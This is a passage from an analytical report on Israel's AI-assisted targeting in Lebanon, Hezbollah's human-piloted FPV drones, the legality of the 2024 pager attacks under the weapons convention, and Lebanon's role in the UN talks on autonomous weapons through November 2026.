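| Zuqaq al-Blat, 18 March, morning | One apartment, with fragments across the street | Mohammed Sherri, political programming director at Al-Manar, and his wife |
| Ain Saadeh, 5 April | An apartment, after two bombs pierced the roof and the floor above | Three residents; the intended target reportedly survived |
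| Zuqaq al-Blat, 18 March, overnight | Three floors | Jad Kobeissi, aged 15; other deaths unconfirmed |
| Jnah, 5 April | Two buildings largely destroyed | Five, according to the health ministry |

The Mar Takla strike shows that Israel could sometimes find one man in a shared home and confine the blast to his room. Wes Bryant, the former Pentagon expert, still thought it was "pure luck" that Kourani's wife and child survived. New Lines could not determine why the other strikes did so much more damage, but poorer intelligence, a different bomb or a weaker building may have been among the reasons. Its reporters cautioned that five strikes were too few to prove a pattern.

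None of this can show whether AI chose the target, because a bomb does the same damage whether an analyst or a program put the address on the list. The results can also be misleading. The strike on Sherri was among the most contained of the five, yet the law professor Adil Haque thought, based on the public evidence, that it was a precise attack on a civilian. In Ain Saadeh, the bombs hit the right building and killed people Israel had not targeted, but the cause could have been bad intelligence, human or automated, or a fuse that went off a floor too early. To find out, an investigator would need the IDF's records of what the software recommended, what data it used and what the approving officer saw.

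### How many of the people flagged would be civilians?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why those records matter. Suppose a system tracks 1,000,000 people, of whom 20,000 are fighters. It flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else, which sounds accurate:

- fighters flagged: 90% of 20,000 = 18,000
- others flagged: 1% of 980,000 = 9,800

The system has flagged 27,800 people, 35% of whom are not fighters. Its 1% error rate produces so many mistakes because non-fighters outnumber fighters 49 to 1.

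The system's operator can change this by raising or lowering the threshold, the score above which the system flags someone. The other two rows below are also invented.

| Threshold | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of those flagged who are not fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 14,000 | 980 | 7% |
| Middle | 18,000 | 9,800 | 35% |
| Loose | 19,000 | 29,400 | 61% |

The system misses 6,000 fighters with the strict threshold and only 1,000 with the loose one, but most of the people it flags with the loose one are not fighters. However much computing power the military has, someone must decide how many civilians may be wrongly flagged to find one more fighter. Vasja Badalic, a Slovenian criminologist who has studied targeting based on metadata, asked Bulos where the military sets the threshold. The IDF does not appear to have published an answer for Lebanon.

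Badalic also warned that relatives, or people who work in propaganda or finance, can have communication patterns like those of fighters. Better data may not solve this problem, because it depends partly on whom the military counts as a fighter. If the military trains a system to treat Hezbollah's liaisons and broadcasters as legitimate targets, men like Turmus and Sherri will appear in its statistics as successes.

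A person who is flagged will not necessarily be killed, because analysts can remove many false matches if they have the time and independent information. But an officer who sees only the phone data that produced the score is likely to repeat the system's mistake.

### Israel's case that AI improves precision

Israeli officers argue that AI makes strikes more accurate as well as more numerous. Commanders who share one live picture are less likely to bomb their own troops or send two units against the same target. Bashi said that in late March a Matzpen program warned soldiers in southern Lebanon of an anti-tank missile within two seconds, and nobody was hurt. According to the leaked documents, drones have also provided air support accurate enough to hit militants a few dozen metres from Israeli soldiers.

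The evidence that AI protects Israeli troops is fairly specific. For Lebanese civilians, the IDF has made only a general claim about precision and has not published figures that would let outsiders compare strikes planned with and without AI. Even if AI makes each strike more precise, civilians could be worse off if it also leads to more strikes. Ben Daniel makes this argument about Gaza, where he says precision became a reason to use more force. If AI halved civilian deaths per strike but tripled the number of strikes, total deaths would rise by half. The IDF says AI made the recent volume of strikes possible, so judging its effect on civilians requires both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike.

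### Hezbollah's drones and its response to surveillance

Hezbollah's most effective new weapon in 2026 was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a human pilot flies into a target using live video from an on-board camera. Hezbollah had these drones by June 2024 but used them widely only from March 2026. They caused most of the IDF's deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah’s Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026).

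The American institute describes a slow process with people in control throughout. One drone finds a target, a commander approves the strike, and an operator flies another drone to attack it. Hezbollah has also launched what the institute calls "swarms" of three or more drones, but separate operators flew them to attack in close succession, and the drones did not coordinate themselves. No evidence was found that Hezbollah's FPV drones choose their own targets.

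Jamming can cut a drone's radio link, which gives armies a reason to let software take over near the target. Hezbollah also has less need for this autonomy because, in most of its recent attacks, it avoided jamming by steering the drone through a fibre-optic cable. It added thermal cameras when Israeli units began moving at night.

Shehadeh said Hezbollah has gone back to smaller, decentralised units and to safer but less convenient communications to escape surveillance. Its drone teams are organised the same way, with at least 90 operators spread across southern Lebanon in small cells. This makes it harder for Israel to find them all through one phone or one commander, but also makes large attacks harder to coordinate. Commanders had left their strongholds for hide-outs elsewhere before 8 April, but Israel still tracked many of them.

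## What has Lebanon said at the UN about autonomous weapons and the pager attacks?

Lebanon has told several UN bodies that Israel's pager and radio attacks of September 2024 were war crimes. It has said much less in its own name about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A treaty on such weapons would probably not cover most AI-assisted strikes on Lebanon, because Israel says a person approves each one.

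### How the attacks worked

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers exploded across Lebanon almost simultaneously, and handheld radios exploded the next day. Hezbollah had reportedly adopted the pagers to protect its members from assassination, according to The Express Tribune's *Lebanese envoy denounces pager explosions as 'war crime' at UNGA*. Israeli intelligence had penetrated the supply chain, so the group bought working devices with explosives hidden in their battery packs. In a statement to the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, on 10 October 2024, Lebanon said Israel had rigged the devices before their export to Lebanon and set them off with electronic messages.

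No reliable source found for this report states that AI played a part in the pager attacks. The attackers sabotaged a supply chain, and people decided when to send the signal that detonated the pagers.

Lebanon's October statement said that dozens of people had died, including women and children, and that more than 3,000 were injured. It said hundreds had been disfigured or had lost a limb or their eyes. In November, Lebanon's *Working Paper* (2024) for a disarmament meeting in Geneva put the deaths at around 40. Russia had put them at 39 on 25 September, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2024). Much of the legal argument depends on how many of the dead and injured belonged to Hezbollah and what those members did for it, which none of these counts shows.

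Israel at first said nothing officially about the pager attacks. A speaker at the Security Council noted its silence on 20 September, according to the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East, including the Palestinian question* (2024). In November Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu told his cabinet that he had approved the operation, and his spokesman confirmed it.

### Were the attacks legal?

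The most specific rule is in Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as mines, booby-traps and blinding lasers. The protocol has bound Israel since 30 April 2001 and Lebanon since 5 October 2017, according to Verdragenbank's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, a Dutch government treaty record. It also covers conflicts between a state and an armed group, so it applies whether Israel was fighting Lebanon or only Hezbollah.

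Article 7 prohibits booby-traps and "other devices" in the form of apparently harmless portable objects that are "specifically designed and constructed to contain explosive material". A booby-trap goes off when the victim disturbs it or does something that seems safe. The protocol's "other devices" include explosives that someone places by hand and sets off remotely. A pager that explodes on a signal looks more like an "other device" than a booby-trap, though lawyers can argue about whether a device sold through a dealer was placed by hand.

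The harder argument is about the words "designed and constructed". The protocol's definition of a booby-trap also covers objects "adapted" to kill, but this ban leaves that word out. A defender of the attacks could therefore argue that these were real pagers, which people used for months, and that Israel only adapted them. Lebanon's case is stronger if Israel had the battery packs or the whole devices made with explosives inside from the start, as later reporting suggests. Lebanon's statements don't settle this. The October statement says Israel rigged the devices, which could mean it adapted them or had them built that way, and the working paper cites article 7 without saying which paragraph Israel broke.

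Another paragraph of the article restricts the use of these weapons in towns and villages where ground forces are not fighting. Anyone who uses them there must either place them on or very near a military objective or take steps to protect civilians, such as issuing a warning. Israel gave no warning. It could argue that a pager was close enough to a legitimate target if it was on a fighter's belt, but that argument fails if the pager was on a kitchen table.

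When Israel joined the protocol, it filed declarations on how it understood several articles. In one, it reserved the right to use "other devices" to destroy food or drink that an enemy force was likely to use. It did not claim an exception for harmless-looking portable objects in any of its declarations on article 7. It said the protocol's criminal penalties should apply only to someone who meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian and knew, or should have known, that the person was a civilian. It also refused to recognise any international tribunal's power to try Israelis under the convention. Those declarations would make a prosecution harder, but they don't make the weapon legal.

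The general laws of war also apply. The rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take precautions, such as checking the target and limiting harm to people nearby.

Lebanon told the First Committee that Israel had targeted thousands of people without knowing who held each device, where they were or who was around them. Israel's best defence is that Hezbollah ordered the devices and gave them to its own people, so Israel had good reason to think that most users were members, and that each device held only a small charge. But Hezbollah also has members of parliament, hospital staff and administrators, whom the law generally protects as civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

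The working paper goes further and accuses Israel of deliberately attacking civilians who were "going about their day". That accusation is harder to support for the operation as a whole, since the devices went to an armed group. The paper's other accusation, that Israel knew the attacks would cause excessive civilian harm, fits the facts better. Proving it would require evidence of what Israeli planners knew about the recipients and how many bystanders they expected to hurt. Research for this report found no court ruling on the attacks.

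### What Lebanon told the UN

Lebanon's envoy, Hadi Hachem, denounced the explosions as a war crime in the General Assembly, The Express Tribune reported. Foreign Minister Abdallah Bou Habib then addressed the Security Council on 20 September. He warned that "no one in this world is safe anymore", according to the United Nations' *9730th Meeting (PM)*. He said the Council's credibility was at stake if it did not condemn the attack and name the perpetrator, and that other states and extremist groups would copy the attack if the world accepted it. The Council did not adopt a resolution on the attacks.

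In the First Committee three weeks later, Lebanon presented the explosions as one of several Israeli cyberattacks. It also accused Israel of jamming GPS signals, which put civilian aircraft at risk, and said the jamming violated the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union. It urged countries that sell weapons to Israel to monitor how Israel uses them and to stop exporting any used unlawfully.

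Lebanon mentioned the pagers in only some of its UN statements that autumn. On 18 October, it told the General Assembly's legal committee that it condemned impunity and attacks on civilians and peacekeepers, but it did not mention the pagers or AI (Permanent Mission of Lebanon to the United Nations, *Statement by Lebanon at the sixth committee*, 2024).

Lebanon raised the attacks with two bodies in Geneva in November. The labour minister at the time, Mustafa Bayram, filed a complaint with the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for workers' rights. Lebanon also submitted its working paper to the annual meeting of CCW member states. In the paper, Lebanon called the attacks an "extreme type of cyber warfare" and asked what would happen if familiar objects such as smartphones and laptops could explode at any moment. It wanted states to condemn the attacks, hold the perpetrators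 accountable and prevent a repeat.

This warning about copycats may be Lebanon's most persuasive point for other governments. They can see the danger of hiding explosives in goods that cross borders every day, even if they disagree about how many victims were fighters. The label "cyber warfare" is less helpful, because electronic messages triggered the devices but a physical explosive did the damage, and the strongest legal claim comes from a treaty about booby-traps.

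### Lebanon's record on autonomous weapons

Countries discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the CCW, the treaty Lebanon invoked over the pagers. The working paper was therefore a natural place to raise both subjects, but neither it nor the First Committee statement of October 2024 mentions autonomous weapons or AI. These two documents are not enough to establish Lebanon's position for the whole period, because it may have said more in 2025 or 2026.

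Searches for this report found no roll call showing how Lebanon voted on the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons, and no Lebanese submission to the Secretary-General's reports on the subject. The Assembly has passed these resolutions every year since 2023. They are not binding, but the votes show how much support there is for new rules. The first passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and the 2024 resolution by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In the First Committee in October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members supported the latest text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Given that total, Lebanon probably voted yes.

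In October 2024 Lebanon also endorsed the statements that Mauritania gave for the Arab Group and Indonesia gave for the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of about 120 mostly developing countries. The Movement has supported a binding agreement on autonomous weapons since 2018, so Lebanon has indirectly supported one too. The Arab Group also criticised Israel's military actions during that debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. But a government can endorse a group's statement without working on every subject in it, so these endorsements are weak evidence that autonomous weapons are a priority for Lebanon.

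Lebanon has done much more about cluster munitions. After Israel fired large numbers of them into the south in 2006, Lebanon joined the 2008 treaty that bans them and hosted a meeting of the treaty's members in Beirut in 2011. States negotiated the treaty outside the CCW because the major military powers would not agree to a ban inside it. Israel has never joined, so the treaty does not bind it.

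### Would a treaty cover the strikes on Lebanon?

The talks concern weapons that can identify, select and attack targets "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. That condition excludes much military AI. If an officer authorises an air strike, the aircraft and its bomb are not an autonomous weapon, even if a program searched phone records, recommended the person as a target and planned the strike.

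The table applies this definition to methods used in or near Lebanon, and to one that is possible.

| Method | Who or what selects the target | Would the treaty cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Software proposes a target and an officer approves the strike | The officer, with the software's help | Probably not |
| Software locates a rocket launcher and the air force attacks it | A person, if someone approves each strike | Probably not |
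| A pilot guides a drone into a target by video | The pilot | No |
| A rigged pager explodes on a remote signal | The people who supplied it and sent the signal | No |
| A drone finds and attacks a target without approval after launch | The drone | Yes |

News coverage often blurs these differences. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) lists Lebanon among the conflicts where armies are using autonomous weapons, "particularly drones". But people fly many of these drones remotely, including Hezbollah's. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that activists themselves say drones able to strike independently have appeared in only a few instances in conflict zones. No documented strike in Lebanon was clearly carried out by such a drone, though this could change with the Israeli military's new branch for unmanned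 systems.

Human approval might also be a less clear dividing line than it appears, since, as the critics point out, an officer can approve a target within seconds. Earlier drafts of the proposed rules required "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which negotiators could define strictly enough to rule out approval without a real check. Even then, the rule would apply only to weapons within the treaty's definition, and a government could say that its targeting software is not a weapon.

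The existing laws of war apply to AI-assisted strikes. An officer who relies on software has the same duty to verify a target as one who relies on an informant. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not add a specific rule for the software, such as a minimum time for review, a maximum error rate or a duty to keep records for investigators.

### The wider discussion of military AI

A separate UN discussion does include targeting software. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to use, and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, especially on uses other than autonomous weapons. Those uses could include software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or plans attacks.

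The 2025 UN draft resolution on autonomous weapons took note of that work and said the two discussions should complement each other. But the wider discussion is further from producing rules, such as limits on targeting software. In October 2025 Italy told the First Committee that it was time to discuss military AI more broadly and "to identify the right forum to do this", according to UN Transcripts' *General debate on all disarmament and international security agenda items*.

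The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, had no mandate to act on military uses of AI. The General Assembly had limited it to non-military AI when creating it in 2025. We found no account of what Kamal Shehadi said there, so we don't know whether he raised the subject anyway.

### The outcome of the talks in November 2026

The CCW states had asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and revised its draft from 2024 onwards. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and a year later more than 70 supported using it as a basis, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts adopted their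 final text in September 2026. In the view of Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text did not reflect all the progress they had made but was a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

The decision then passed to the CCW Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. Deen reported that Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding agreement with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Lebanon did not join Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control.

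The proposal failed, and on 21 November the conference agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord, with no commitment to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could take a more pessimistic view. The Associated Press reported that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. A headline for The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* also named Israel as an opponent of the talks.

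The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any member, including Israel, can block a proposal. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for cluster munitions, and Lebanon could join them. They could write strict rules more easily there, but Israel could again refuse to sign. Even a binding agreement in 2028 would do little about AI-assisted strikes on Lebanon if it covered only weapons that attack without human approval.
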